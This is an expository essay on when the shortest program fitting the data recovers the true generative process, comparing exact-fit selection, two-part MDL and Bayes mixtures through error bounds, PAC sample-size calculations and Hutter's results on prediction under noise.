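# When does the shortest program that fits the data recover the true generative model?

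## What is being selected, and what would count as recovering the true model?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, but it is vague without a measure of simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that applies to any subject, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses the hypothesis. With this measure, the razor becomes the rule of choosing the shortest program that fits the observations, and one can prove theorems about that rule.

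Suppose the record is one sample from a true process, P, which is a probability distribution over sequences of observations. A simulator is a program that runs the mechanism behind P and so produces observations of the same kind. The rule selects a program without reference to P. Whether it selects the simulator, or at least a program that makes the same predictions, depends on how much data there is, how noisy the data are, what "fits" means, and what we would count as finding the right program.

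### Programs as hypotheses

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats regularity as anything that allows a description shorter than the data, and illustrates this with three binary sequences, each 10,000 bits long. The first is 2,500 repetitions of 0001. The second records the tosses of a fair coin. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. A one-line loop can print the first, and the only part of the loop that grows with the sequence length n is the number of repetitions, which takes about log n bits to state. With overwhelming probability, no program that prints the second is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence. The third can be compressed to some fixed fraction of its length.

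The standard language for describing hypotheses is that of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and an endless tape to read and write on. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine given its description, much as a program written in one general-purpose language can interpret programs written in another. Once a universal machine is fixed, every hypothesis has a definite length in bits, though a different machine would give lengths that differ by up to a constant. No algorithm finds the shortest program in every case.

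For sequences of observations, it is convenient to use the machine in Hutter (2005), *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes to a one-way output tape, so it cannot take back a symbol once it has written it, and it need never halt. A program fits the data if its output begins with the data, and whatever it prints afterwards is a forecast. This idea goes back at least to the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that John McCarthy wondered there whether, if a machine produces the start of a sequence and then carries on, its continuation would be a reasonable extrapolation.

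Such a program predicts with certainty, which suits the repeating sequence but not the one with a fifth of 1s. A hypothesis for the latter has to be a probability distribution Q, and its program computes, for any finite string x, the probability Q(x) that the observations begin with x. The description length K(Q) is the length in bits of the shortest such program. A deterministic hypothesis is the special case in which Q(x) is 1 for the beginnings of one particular sequence and 0 for everything else. Programs are finite strings, so there are only countably many of them, and the hypothesis class, the set we select from, is therefore countable too. We assume that the true process belongs to this class, and statisticians call it misspecification when it does not.

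### Code lengths and probabilities

Much of what follows depends on adding the length of a program to the logarithm of a probability. We can add them because a code length and a probability are two ways of writing the same quantity.

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each possible message. If every binary string stands for itself, 0000 could mean 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A prefix code avoids this ambiguity because no codeword is the beginning of another. Their example gives the numbers 1 to 4 the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 1421 then becomes 0111100, which a receiver reading from the left can split in only one way. Programs need the same property so that the machine can detect where a program ends, and programs that have it are called self-delimiting.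 Marking the end adds little to the length. If an n-bit string is preceded by its length, written in a form that marks its own end, the result takes about n + 2 log2 n + 1 bits.

A prefix code cannot have too many short codewords. If its codewords have lengths l1, l2, and so on, then

2^(-l1) + 2^(-l2) + ... ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves it by matching each codeword to the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that codeword. A codeword of length l then occupies an interval of length 2^(-l). No codeword begins another, so the intervals do not overlap, and their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, we can construct a code by laying the intervals side by side from 0, longest first, and using the first l binary digits of each interval's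 left end as its codeword. In the example above, the intervals have lengths 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1.

The quantities 2^(-l) are therefore like probabilities in that they are positive and add up to at most 1. Conversely, a message with probability p can be given a codeword of length -log2 p, rounded up to a whole number. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality because the probabilities add up to 1, so a prefix code with these lengths exists. The Shannon-Fano code is the usual construction. A message with probability 1/2 gets a codeword of one bit, and a message with probability 1/1024 gets one of ten bits. Rounding adds less than one bit per message, so if the entire data sequence is encoded as a single message, it adds less than one bit in total.

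The average cost, when the messages really do come with the probabilities for which one built the code, is the entropy of the distribution:

H(P) = sum over x of P(x) · (-log2 P(x)).

No prefix code has an average length below the entropy, and the best one is within a bit of it. If the sequence with a fifth of 1s is treated as tosses of a biased coin, a 1 takes 2.32 bits and a 0 takes 0.32. The average is 0.72 bits per toss, so the 10,000 tosses take about 7,220 bits, and the sequence compresses to a fixed fraction of its length, about 72%. When observations depend on earlier ones, the corresponding figure is the entropy rate, which is how many bits per observation remain unpredictable even to somebody who knows the true process.

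Somebody who codes the same tosses as if the coin were fair spends one bit on each, 0.28 more than necessary, or about 2,780 bits over the whole record. This average excess is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) of P from Q:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) · log2 [P(x)/Q(x)].

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric. Fair tosses coded as if they came from the biased coin take 0.32 extra bits each.

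### Three ways to use short programs

Exact-fit selection, also known as a one-part code, takes the shortest program whose output begins with exactly the data so far, x. That program's length is the monotone complexity of x, which Hutter writes as Km(x). To predict what comes next, one lets the program keep running. Hutter's formulation instead chooses the next symbol so that the extended sequence has the shortest possible program. The selected program's next symbol always meets this condition, because printing x plus another symbol never takes fewer bits than printing x alone. Exact-fit selection does not separate noise from the rest of the data, so the program must also print any measurement errors.

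Two-part MDL (for minimum description length) chooses the hypothesis Q that minimises

K(Q) - log2 Q(x).

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. The second is the number needed to state the data to a receiver who already has the hypothesis, using the code that would be best if the hypothesis were true. A more elaborate hypothesis raises the first term and may lower the second. *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (Wallace and Georgeff, 1983) gives an example with points scattered on a square. Listing the coordinates of one set of points takes 317.7 bits. Stating a straight line and then the points' positions relative to it takes 294.9. Adding a second line raises the total to 298.7, because stating the line takes more bits than it saves. For another set of points, a description with two lines takes 309.0 bits, while one with a single line takes 320.8,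 which is more than listing the coordinates takes.

The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so the length of the first part depends on the code used for hypotheses. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of the simple version of the method. Using programs for a universal machine limits this dependence. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are universal two-part codes, whose shortest total length on any dataset exceeds that of any other two-part code by at most a constant.

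A two-part MDL message combined with a fixed decoder is an ordinary program that prints x. Wallace and Georgeff set up their definition this way, with one deterministic machine that reads the theory, then the coded data, and reproduces the record. The shortest exact-fit program is therefore at most a constant longer than the best two-part message. Two-part MDL keeps only Q and uses it to predict that z comes next with probability Q(xz)/Q(x), discarding the bits that encoded the particular data. Exact-fit selection instead keeps the whole program, without separating general regularities from details specific to the data.

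The Bayes mixture selects nothing. It predicts with a weighted average of all the hypotheses,

Bayes(x) = sum over Q of w_Q · Q(x),

where the weight w_Q is proportional to 2^(-K(Q)). The Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights have a finite sum. The probability that z comes next is Bayes(xz)/Bayes(x). After the data x, a hypothesis has a share in the average proportional to 2^(-K(Q)) · Q(x), and this share is largest exactly where K(Q) - log2 Q(x) is smallest. So two-part MDL, as Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes, picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability and drops the others.

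Solomonoff's version of the mixture is defined directly over programs. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of fair coin tosses. A program of length l occurs with probability 2^(-l), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(-l) over all programs whose output begins with x, excluding those that only add unread bits to a shorter one. The largest term in the sum comes from the shortest of these programs, which is the one exact-fit selection would choose.

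### Where the procedures came from

Solomonoff, who had attended Rudolf Carnap's course on probability in Chicago, wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. In a 1960 technical report, he proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(-n) if its shortest description has n binary digits. Among the difficulties Gács and Vitányi list is that the weights 2^(-n) sum to infinity over all binary strings, because each length contributes a total of 1. Self-delimiting programs fix this. Another difficulty was that longer descriptions of the same data also seemed relevant to its probability. This led Solomonoff to the mixture, which he published in full in 1964. Kolmogorov reached the same measure of complexity from questions about randomness and information, and published in 1965.

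The two-part code has a separate origin. Chris Wallace and David Boulton used it in 1968 in Snob, a program that sorts data into classes. Grünwald writes that Wallace did not know of Kolmogorov complexity when he developed his ideas. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Sources disagree about what influenced him. Gács and Vitányi say Rissanen traced the idea to Solomonoff, while Grünwald writes that Rissanen did not know of Solomonoff's work at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov's paper and by Hirotugu Akaike's criterion for choosing between statistical models.

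Rissanen would have objected to asking whether any of this recovers the truth. In his view, a statistician has only data and models, and the assumption that one of the models generated the data is usually false. Grünwald is sympathetic but still thinks the question is worth asking as a sanity check, because a method that cannot find the truth when it is among the hypotheses deserves little trust when it is not.

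### Four things "recover" could mean

In the strictest sense, recovery means finding the simulator's exact program text. No amount of data could establish that, because adding instructions that do nothing to any program for P produces infinitely many different programs for the same distribution. A preference for short programs removes these unnecessary instructions, but it does not guarantee finding the original program. For example, many different series yield the digits of π, and someone who sees only the digits cannot tell which series a machine is using.

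A weaker requirement is that the selected distribution Q equal the true distribution P, so that Q(x) = P(x) for every finite string x, whatever program computes Q. Identification, in this sense, means that from some time on the selected hypothesis is P. This is stronger than stabilisation, which means only that the selection eventually stops changing, possibly on a wrong hypothesis.

Identifying the true process can be impossible, however much data there is. Hutter describes two processes that behave identically forever if the first observation is a 1, but differ if it is a 0. Once a 1 has come up, the observer can never learn which process produced it. This no longer matters for prediction, because both processes will behave the same way from then on.

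This suggests judging the selected hypothesis by its forecasts, using either of two tests. The weaker test is whether the probabilities that Q assigns to the next observation approach those of P. The stronger test covers the whole future, using the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event that the rest of the sequence could settle, such as "a 0 will turn up at some point". This gap is the total variation distance, and if it shrinks to zero, P and Q agree in the limit on the probability of every such event. "Predictive convergence" can mean passing either test, so any claim of it needs to specify which.

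An observer can predict almost perfectly while giving the true hypothesis almost no probability. Suppose that all ravens are black, and that an observer begins by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely. After seeing 1,000 black ravens, the observer gives the next one a probability of 1001/1002, or 99.9%, of being black, and this gets closer to the true value of 1 with each further raven. Yet Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) calculate in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, in a population of a million, the same observer gives the statement that all ravens are black a probability of about 0.1%. The probability is this low because the small chance that each unseen raven is not black accumulates over the whole population. If the population is infinite, the probability is zero after any finite number of black ravens.

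Agreement about the whole future implies agreement about the next step, and identification implies both. The examples of the ravens and the two processes with a common future show that neither implication holds in reverse. Since the Bayes mixture never selects a hypothesis, only the two predictive standards apply to it directly.

### A running example

Suppose the shortest program for an infinite binary sequence is 1,000 bits long. This program, the simulator, emits one bit per step. Noise flips each bit independently with a fixed probability ε, smaller than one half, before the observer sees it. The observer knows neither the simulator nor ε.

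If ε is zero, the record is simply the simulator's output. Otherwise the true process P is a distribution over noisy records, and a record of n bits that contains k flips has the probability

P(x) = ε^k · (1 - ε)^(n-k).

A program that computes P contains the simulator, a short routine for the noise and the value of ε. So K(P) is a little over 1,000 bits, provided that ε has a short description, such as 1/10. Exact-fit selection has to find a program that prints the whole record, including every flip. Two-part MDL can choose P and encode the flips separately, using -log2 P(x) bits. The Bayes mixture initially gives P a weight of roughly 2^(-K(P)), and its performance then depends on how quickly the data raise that weight. A method has to get both the clean sequence and ε right to identify P, but it can predict the next bit as P does just by putting probability 1 - ε, at each step, on the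 bit that the simulator is about to emit.

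## How much data is enough when there is no noise?

When the noise rate in the running example is zero, we need only consider deterministic hypotheses. If such a hypothesis fits, stating the data takes no further bits, so two-part MDL and exact-fit selection both choose the shortest hypothesis that fits. How much data they need depends heavily on how the data arrive. An observer who watches a single sequence can need far more data than one who draws independent examples.

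### Learning by elimination

The observer lists the hypotheses from shortest to longest as Q1, Q2, and so on. Programs that print the same sequence count as one hypothesis, and any fixed rule can break ties in length. At each step, the observer predicts the next symbol using the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the data so far. The observer keeps using that hypothesis until a prediction is wrong, then drops it permanently because it no longer fits the data.

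Each error therefore removes at least one hypothesis from the list, but never the true one, which makes no errors. Hutter observes in his 2009 paper that if the true hypothesis is m-th on the list, the observer makes at most m - 1 errors in predicting the next symbol, however long the sequence is. He calls this classical Gold-style learning, after E. Mark Gold, who studied learning in the limit in the 1960s.

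Unfortunately, m can be enormous. The Kraft inequality allows at most 2^K programs of K bits or fewer, because each adds at least 2^(-K) to a sum that cannot exceed 1. So m is at most 2^K. For the 1,000-bit simulator, this limit on the number of errors is a 302-digit number.

Hutter gives a class of sequences for which the bound of m - 1 errors is exact. The i-th member, Qi, is i ones followed by zeros forever. Suppose the truth is Q4, or 1111000... All the hypotheses correctly predict that the first symbol is 1. Q1 then predicts a 0, but another 1 arrives. The observer moves on to Q2 and then Q3, which fail in the same way. Q4 predicts every remaining symbol correctly, so the observer makes three errors in total. If the truth is the millionth member, the observer makes 999,999 errors. Yet Hutter's code uses about 2 log2 i bits for Qi, so it describes the millionth member in only about 40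 bits. The number of errors is thus exponential in the description length.

The observer makes many errors in this example because the class lacks the sequence of all ones. If we put that sequence first in the list, the observer predicts 1 until the first 0 arrives. After that, only the true hypothesis fits, so the observer makes one error in total. A bound like 2^K describes the worst possible list, and a particular list may lead to far fewer errors.

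### Letting the hypotheses vote

The Bayes mixture avoids the exponential worst case by keeping every hypothesis that still fits. In its simplest form, it is a vote on the next bit with the usual weights, 2^(-K(Q)), and the observer predicts whichever symbol has more weight behind it. When the vote is wrong, the hypotheses that carried it held at least half of the surviving weight, and the observer drops all of them together. The weights start with a total of at most 1, so after E errors the surviving weight is at most 2^(-E). It is also at least 2^(-K(P)), because the true hypothesis always survives. Therefore

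2^(-K(P)) ≤ 2^(-E), and so E ≤ K(P).

For the 1,000-bit simulator, the vote is wrong at most 1,000 times.

The class of ones followed by zeros shows how this happens. Let the i-th hypothesis have a weight proportional to 1/i^2, which corresponds to a code length of about 2 log2 i bits. After a single 1, the hypothesis Q1 has one unit of weight and predicts a 0. The later hypotheses all predict a 1 but have only 0.64 units together, so the vote goes to 0, which is wrong. After a second 1, Q2 has 0.25 units against 0.39 for the later ones, so the vote goes to 1. It stays at 1 until the true switch to zeros, where it makes its second and last error. Elimination makes 999,999 errors on the same sequence, and the general bound for the vote is about 40.

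A mixture that assigns probabilities instead of predicting by vote has a similar guarantee. At each step, let p be the probability it gives to the symbol that comes next. The shortfall 1 - p is at most -ln p. Over the whole record x, the terms -ln p sum to -ln Bayes(x), because the product of the successive probabilities is Bayes(x). The mixture includes the true hypothesis with weight 2^(-K(P)), so Bayes(x) is at least that weight. Hutter (2006) uses this argument in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* to show that the shortfalls over the entire infinite sequence sum to at most K(P) ln 2, which is about 693 when K(P) = 1,000.

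No method can do much better than this for all true processes. There are 2^k strings that consist of k bits followed by infinitely many zeros, and most of them need about k bits to describe. For any deterministic prediction method, exactly one of these strings contradicts all of the first k predictions, and the average number of errors over all the strings is at least k/2. Hutter concludes that for most true processes, on the order of K(P) errors are unavoidable. Selecting one hypothesis can therefore be exponentially worse than averaging over all of them, and Poland and Hutter prove in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005) that this gap remains when the data are noisy.

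### Few errors but a long wait

An observer can take arbitrarily long to find the truth even when the number of errors it makes is limited. Hutter's example has two hypotheses, "all ones" and "n ones, then zeros", and the second is true. The observer makes only one next-step error, at the switch, but holds the wrong hypothesis until then, and n can be as large as we like. No method could tell the two apart sooner, because the first n symbols are the same under both.

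A short description of the truth also doesn't guarantee a short wait. Writing n in binary and marking where it ends takes a little over log2 n bits, so even an ordinary n is nearly exponential in the length of its description. Some numbers are far larger relative to their descriptions. 10^(10^100) takes only a few characters to write, and a short program can specify much larger ones. No computable function of K gives an upper bound on the wait for every sequence with a K-bit program.

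An observer who forecasts several steps ahead can repeat an error before seeing the symbol that reveals it. Suppose the observer always forecasts the next three symbols, and the hypotheses are three ones followed by zeros, six ones followed by zeros, and so on. If the truth comes later in the list, the first hypothesis is wrong about the fourth symbol. The observer gets that symbol wrong after seeing one, two and three symbols, and discovers the error only when the fourth arrives. Each wrong hypothesis can therefore cause three wrong forecasts, and with forecasts of h symbols the limit on errors rises to h · (m - 1). For forecasts of the entire future, the number of errors is still finite, but there is no limit in terms of m alone.

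Elimination eventually identifies the true process, P. Every hypothesis ahead of P on the list differs from P somewhere, so the data eventually contradict it. Once all of them have been ruled out, the observer selects P and never changes again. But the observer can't tell from the data when this has happened. Even after a million ones, the next observation could contradict "all ones".

The same goes for the mixture. Since its shortfalls add up to at most 693, it gives the true next symbol a probability below 0.99 at no more than 69,315 steps. These steps can come at any time, even after a billion steps without one.

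### Independent examples

The situation is different if the observer can sample. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) uses the example of "medium build", defined for men as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not know these limits. It is given the weights and heights of men picked at random from some population, each correctly labeled "medium" or "not medium", and has to produce a rule from them. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels another man picked at random from the same population.

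Leslie Valiant introduced this way of judging learners in 1984, and it later became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that an efficient method of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the observations is also an efficient method of PAC learning.

The core of the proof is short, and Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani present it in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*. Let r be the error rate we will tolerate (the usual symbol, ε, already stands for the noise in the running example), and let δ be the risk we accept that the sample will mislead us. Consider a single bad rule, with an error rate above r. Each example contradicts it with probability greater than r. Since the examples are independent, the probability that the rule fits all n of them is less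 than (1 - r)^n, which is at most e^(-rn).

The learner searches among many rules, however, and if there are enough bad ones, some may fit by luck. At most 2^K rules have descriptions of K bits or fewer. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any bad rule of this length fits the whole sample is less than

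2^K · e^(-rn).

This is at most δ if

n ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / r.

The true rule is K bits long and always fits the data, so the shortest rule that fits is at most K bits long. With n or more examples, that rule's error is therefore at most r, except with probability δ.

For a true rule of 1,000 bits and r = δ = 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, and the learner needs 69,776 examples. Testing a single rule chosen in advance would take only 461, so nearly all of the examples go towards ruling out competing rules. Reducing the risk δ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only another 921 examples, whereas halving the tolerated error r doubles the total.

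This calculation uses K, which the learner does not know. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a version that does not need it. Divide the risk δ among the rules, so that a rule h with a description of K(h) bits gets the share δ · 2^(-K(h)). By the same argument as before, the probability that h fits all n examples even though its error exceeds

(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

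is at most its share. The shares add up to no more than δ, again by the Kraft inequality, so with probability at least 1 - δ this limit holds for all the fitting rules at once. The learner can find a rule, count its bits and read off the limit. If a rule of only 300 bits fits 69,776 examples, its error is at most 0.3%. It does not matter here whether a true rule exists, because the limit depends only on the rule that the learner found and on how well it fits.

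Langford stresses that the learner must settle on the code before seeing the examples. Otherwise the learner could give the shortest codeword to a table of the labels it has just seen. In a code chosen beforehand, a table that stores an arbitrary list of labels generally takes at least one bit per example. The limit on its error is then above ln 2, or about 69%, which is higher than the error rate from guessing. The proof otherwise uses only the codewords' lengths, so any other ordering of the rules would also give such a limit if it were fixed in advance. That is a reason to doubt, as Cosma Shalizi does in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), that results like this prove Occam's razor.

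The rule does not have to be the shortest one. The theorem lets its length grow with the number of examples, as long as it grows more slowly than the sample does. In the form that Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, give, the learner's rule may have up to s^b · n^a bits, where s is the length of the true rule and a is less than 1. The required number of examples is then the larger of

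(2/r) · ln(1/δ) and ((2 ln 2) · s^b / r)^(1/(1-a)).

With s = 1,000, b = 1 and a = 0, this gives about 139,000 examples, twice the earlier figure because the formula is looser. If the learner may choose rules whose length also grows with the square root of the sample size (a = 1/2), it still learns but needs about 19 billion examples.

Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. If an efficient method learns in Valiant's sense, we can treat the sample itself as the population and run the method on random draws from it. This gives a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of the sample, and adding a list of those exceptions makes the rule fit everything. If the sample is large, the rule and the list together take fewer bits than the labels. The argument works only for kinds of rule to which we can attach such a list. In Board and Pitt's version, the length of the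 final rule also depended on δ. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removes this dependence.

### How many of these examples are necessary?

The 69,776 figure is an upper limit, and a learner may need fewer examples. Li and his co-authors quote a lower limit in terms of the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. For some distribution of cases, any method needs more than (d - 1)/(32r) examples. Suppose that the K bits of a rule are its answers to K separate questions. Then d equals K, and a learner can only guess the answer to a question it has not yet seen. With K = 1,000 and r = 0.01, the lower limit is about 3,122. The two limits differ by a factor of 22, but both grow in proportion to K, so the number of examples needed to guarantee success on rules of this kind does too.

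More structure in the rules can sometimes lower the upper limit. Li and colleagues lower it by counting the bits needed to describe the learner's rule to someone who already knows the true one. Their example is reconstructing a DNA sequence of three billion letters from random fragments of about 500 letters each. The usual method repeatedly merges the two fragments with the largest overlap. Its output may contain mistakes, but it consists of pieces of the true sequence, so anyone who has that sequence can describe the output by listing where the pieces come from and how they join. Assuming the output is at most twice as long as the shortest possible reconstruction, the required number of fragments falls by a factor of about seven.

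### Why sampling makes such a difference

Elimination on a sequence can lead to exponentially many errors, while the number of independent examples needed is linear in K. The two settings can be compared by counting errors in both, with exact-fit selection predicting the label of each new independent example from the examples before it. The argument above implies that the shortest fitting rule has an expected error of at most (K ln 2 + 1)/n after n examples. With K = 1,000, summing this bound over the first million examples, capped at 1 per example, gives fewer than 5,800 expected errors. On the sequence of ones, the same procedure can be wrong at every step of the first million except the first.

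In that sequence, each new symbol contradicts only the hypothesis that the observer has just adopted. The hypotheses further down the list are also false, but they disagree with the truth only at later symbols, which the observer cannot skip ahead to see. An independent example, by contrast, tests every rule at once. A rule that is wrong in one case out of a hundred has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing at each draw, whatever its place on the list. The expected number of bad rules that remain therefore shrinks by a constant factor with every example, so eliminating 2^K of them takes a number of examples proportional to K.

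| K (bits) | Most next-step errors by elimination, on a sequence | Most errors by weighted vote, on a sequence | Independent examples that suffice for 1% error with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,154 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,847 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 100 | 7,392 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,000 | 69,776 |

The late switch is harmless when the learner sees positions chosen at random instead of reading in order. If the first million positions of a sequence are 500,000 ones followed by 500,000 zeros, a learner who reads from the beginning has to get through all the ones before "all ones" fails. A learner who samples from those million positions at random can rule it out with a single draw from the second half, and seven draws have a better than 99% chance of including one.

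Now suppose that the switch comes just before the last of the million positions. A sample of 69,776 draws has a 93% chance of missing that position, and if it does, the learner keeps the shorter but false rule, "all ones". The guarantee still holds, because the rule's error is one in a million, far below the tolerated 1%. When draws are independent, a difference that the sample is likely to miss will also rarely affect the next draw.

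### Low error and the true rule

The theorem therefore guarantees accurate prediction but not recovery of the true rule, as the example of medium build shows. Blumer and his colleagues analyse a learner who draws the smallest rectangle, on a chart of weight against height, that contains all the men labelled "medium". This rectangle always lies inside the true one. To bound its error, they mark a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, each containing a share r/4 of the population. Once the sample includes a man from each strip, the error is at most r, and (4/r) · ln(4/δ) examples are enough for this with probability 1 - δ. For r = δ = 0.01, that is 2,397 men. The proof does not use description length. If the measurements are exact real numbers spread smoothly over the population, the learner's limits will almost surely never coincide with the true ones, though the error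 keeps shrinking as the sample grows.

All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his results. In his example of predicting rain from air pressure and cloud cover, he considers independence a reasonable approximation for well-separated days, but not exactly true even then. Kearns and Vazirani likewise describe the theorem as a justification of Occam's principle "albeit in a restricted setting". According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, passages like this could easily lead readers to believe that the field's pioneers thought their theorems were relevant to justifying the razor philosophically, at least for noiseless and independent data.

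A rule's accuracy in the population the sample came from implies nothing about its accuracy in a population with a different distribution. Suppose that hardly any of the men in the sample stand between 5'11" and 6'0", and that the learner's rectangle stops at 5'11". In the original population, this rule may be right more than 99% of the time. In a group of men whose heights are all within that inch, it would call none of them medium and would be wrong about every man who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds.

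## What happens if the program must reproduce noisy data exactly?

When noise flips some of the bits, requiring an exact fit permanently eliminates the simulator at the first flipped bit, because its output doesn't match the data there. The remaining programs all contain a description of the noise.

### How the program grows

Suppose noise flips one bit in ten (ε = 1/10). A flip takes 3.32 bits to state and an unflipped bit takes 0.15. The average is 0.469 bits per step, which is the entropy rate of the true process. A two-part message that states P and then the flips takes about K(P) - log2 P(x) bits, and the shortest exact-fit program is at most a constant longer. For n = 10,000, this bound is about 1,000 + 4,690 = 5,690 bits. The number of flips typically varies by about 30 from one record to another, which changes the total by about 95 bits.

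Other programs can't be much shorter. The shortest programs for the different records of length n form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality, the probability of getting a record x whose shortest program is more than c bits shorter than -log2 P(x) is less than 2^(-c). For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million, so the 4,690 bits can rarely be reduced by much. The simulator's 1,000 bits are also unavoidable once the record is long enough to determine the simulator, because a short routine could then work out both the simulator and the flips from the record.

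For short records, the shortest program need not contain the simulator. Storing the record directly takes about one bit per observation, which is less than 1,000 + 0.469n bits until n reaches about 1,883. Beyond that length, the simulator makes up a shrinking share of the program, about 18% at 10,000 steps and 0.2% at a million, where the program is about 470,000 bits long.

The selection also never settles on one program. Because the next flip is independent of everything so far, no program can match the next bit with a probability above 0.9. On average, the selected program fails within ten steps, and its chance of matching the next hundred bits is less than one in 37,000. Program length can grow in the same way without random noise, since chaotic systems also produce data that no short program prints.

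### Forecasts from program lengths

A program that keeps changing might still predict well. Hutter (2003), in *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity*, studied this question, and his 2005 paper extended the answer. He gives each string x the score m(x) = 2^(-Km(x)), where Km(x) is again the length of the shortest exact-fit program. The forecast for the next symbol z is then

m(xz)/m(x) = 2^(-(Km(xz) - Km(x))).

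A symbol scores 1 if the program can print it without getting longer, 1/2 if printing it takes one extra bit, and 1/4 if it takes two.

Without noise, these forecasts converge. If the simulator is 1,000 bits long, Km never exceeds 1,000. Each increase is at least one bit, so the true next symbol scores less than 1 at most 1,000 times. Hutter calls this fast convergence on the sequence.

The scores of symbols that do not occur are harder to control, because the scores need not add up to 1. Two programs of the same length can agree on the whole record and then print different symbols, so that both symbols score 1. In 2003 Hutter wrote that it was unclear how the scores of non-occurring symbols behave, and in 2005 he showed that they can converge very slowly. He constructed a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, and almost all the other 64-bit programs each print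 a different number of zeros and then a 1. If the data are all zeros, 0 and 1 tie at each of the first 2^64 - 2 steps. An observer who predicts 1 at every tie makes about 1.8 × 10^19 errors.

The Bayes mixture predicts well on this machine. At each step, only one of the surviving 64-bit programs prints a 1 next and the others print a 0, so the probabilities the mixture assigns to a 1 add up to only about 44 over the whole run.

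### Why the forecasts fail under noise

Hutter's main argument against exact-fit prediction in the noisy case depends only on programs having whole numbers of bits, so the scores can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the true process produces a 1 with probability 3/8 at every step, the score for a 1 is always wrong by at least 1/8, no matter how long the record is.

One could rescale the scores for 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. The possible forecasts are then

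..., 1/9, 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, ...

and a process that produces a 1 with probability 5/12 falls midway between 1/3 and 1/2. The forecast is wrong by at least 1/12 at every step. In the running example, the right probability for the bit that the simulator is about to emit is 0.9, and the nearest available value is 8/9. Letting the selected program run on is no solution either, because it predicts every symbol with certainty.

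An error of 0.011 doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to name the more likely symbol, but other decisions depend on the exact probability. Suppose, using numbers from Hutter's proof, that it rains each day with probability 2/5. Going out without a coat carries a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. Carrying an umbrella carries a loss of 3/8 in any weather, and staying at home carries a loss of 2/3 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. The umbrella is the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.375 against 0.4 for each of the others. But an observer will choose it only if they put the probability of rain between 3/8 and 7/16. The rescaled scores never fall in that range, so the observer never takes the umbrella and loses an average of 0.4 a day.

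Exact-fit prediction can also misidentify which symbol is more likely. The following example is a small case of a general construction by Hutter. The data come in blocks of eleven symbols, with 1,024 equally likely blocks. One block is 0 followed by ten 1s, and the other 1,023 begin with 1. The machine reads a ten-bit codeword for each block, but it holds back its output until it reads the codeword for the block that begins with 0.

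When the observer forecasts the first bit of a block, a program that prints the record followed by a 0 needs the codewords for the blocks so far and the codeword for the rare block. A program that prints the record followed by a 1 also needs a codeword for a block that begins with 1, before the rare block's codeword releases the output. This extra codeword makes the program ten bits longer, so the observer predicts a 0 at the start of every block, although the probability of a 1 is 99.9%.

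Hutter makes this machine universal by letting it also run the programs of an ordinary universal machine, each behind a 31-bit prefix. Most random records can't be compressed enough for these extra programs to help, and the errors continue forever with probability at least 1,023/1,024.

The example with blocks relies on an unusual machine. Hutter expects exact-fit prediction to fail in this way on other machines too, but leaves this as an open problem. The argument from whole numbers of bits applies to every machine. Hutter does not claim that exact-fit prediction fails on sequences that occur in practice, where modest additional assumptions might be enough for good predictions.

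### Close code lengths, distant predictions

These failures are surprising because m is very close to Solomonoff's mixture M. Leonid Levin proved that, for almost every sequence that a computable process generates, the shortest program is longer than -log2 M(x) by an amount that stays bounded as the record grows. Measures this close can still give different forecasts. Hutter points out that a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi mistakenly inferred from this closeness that choosing the symbol with the shortest program is eventually as good as choosing the most probable one.

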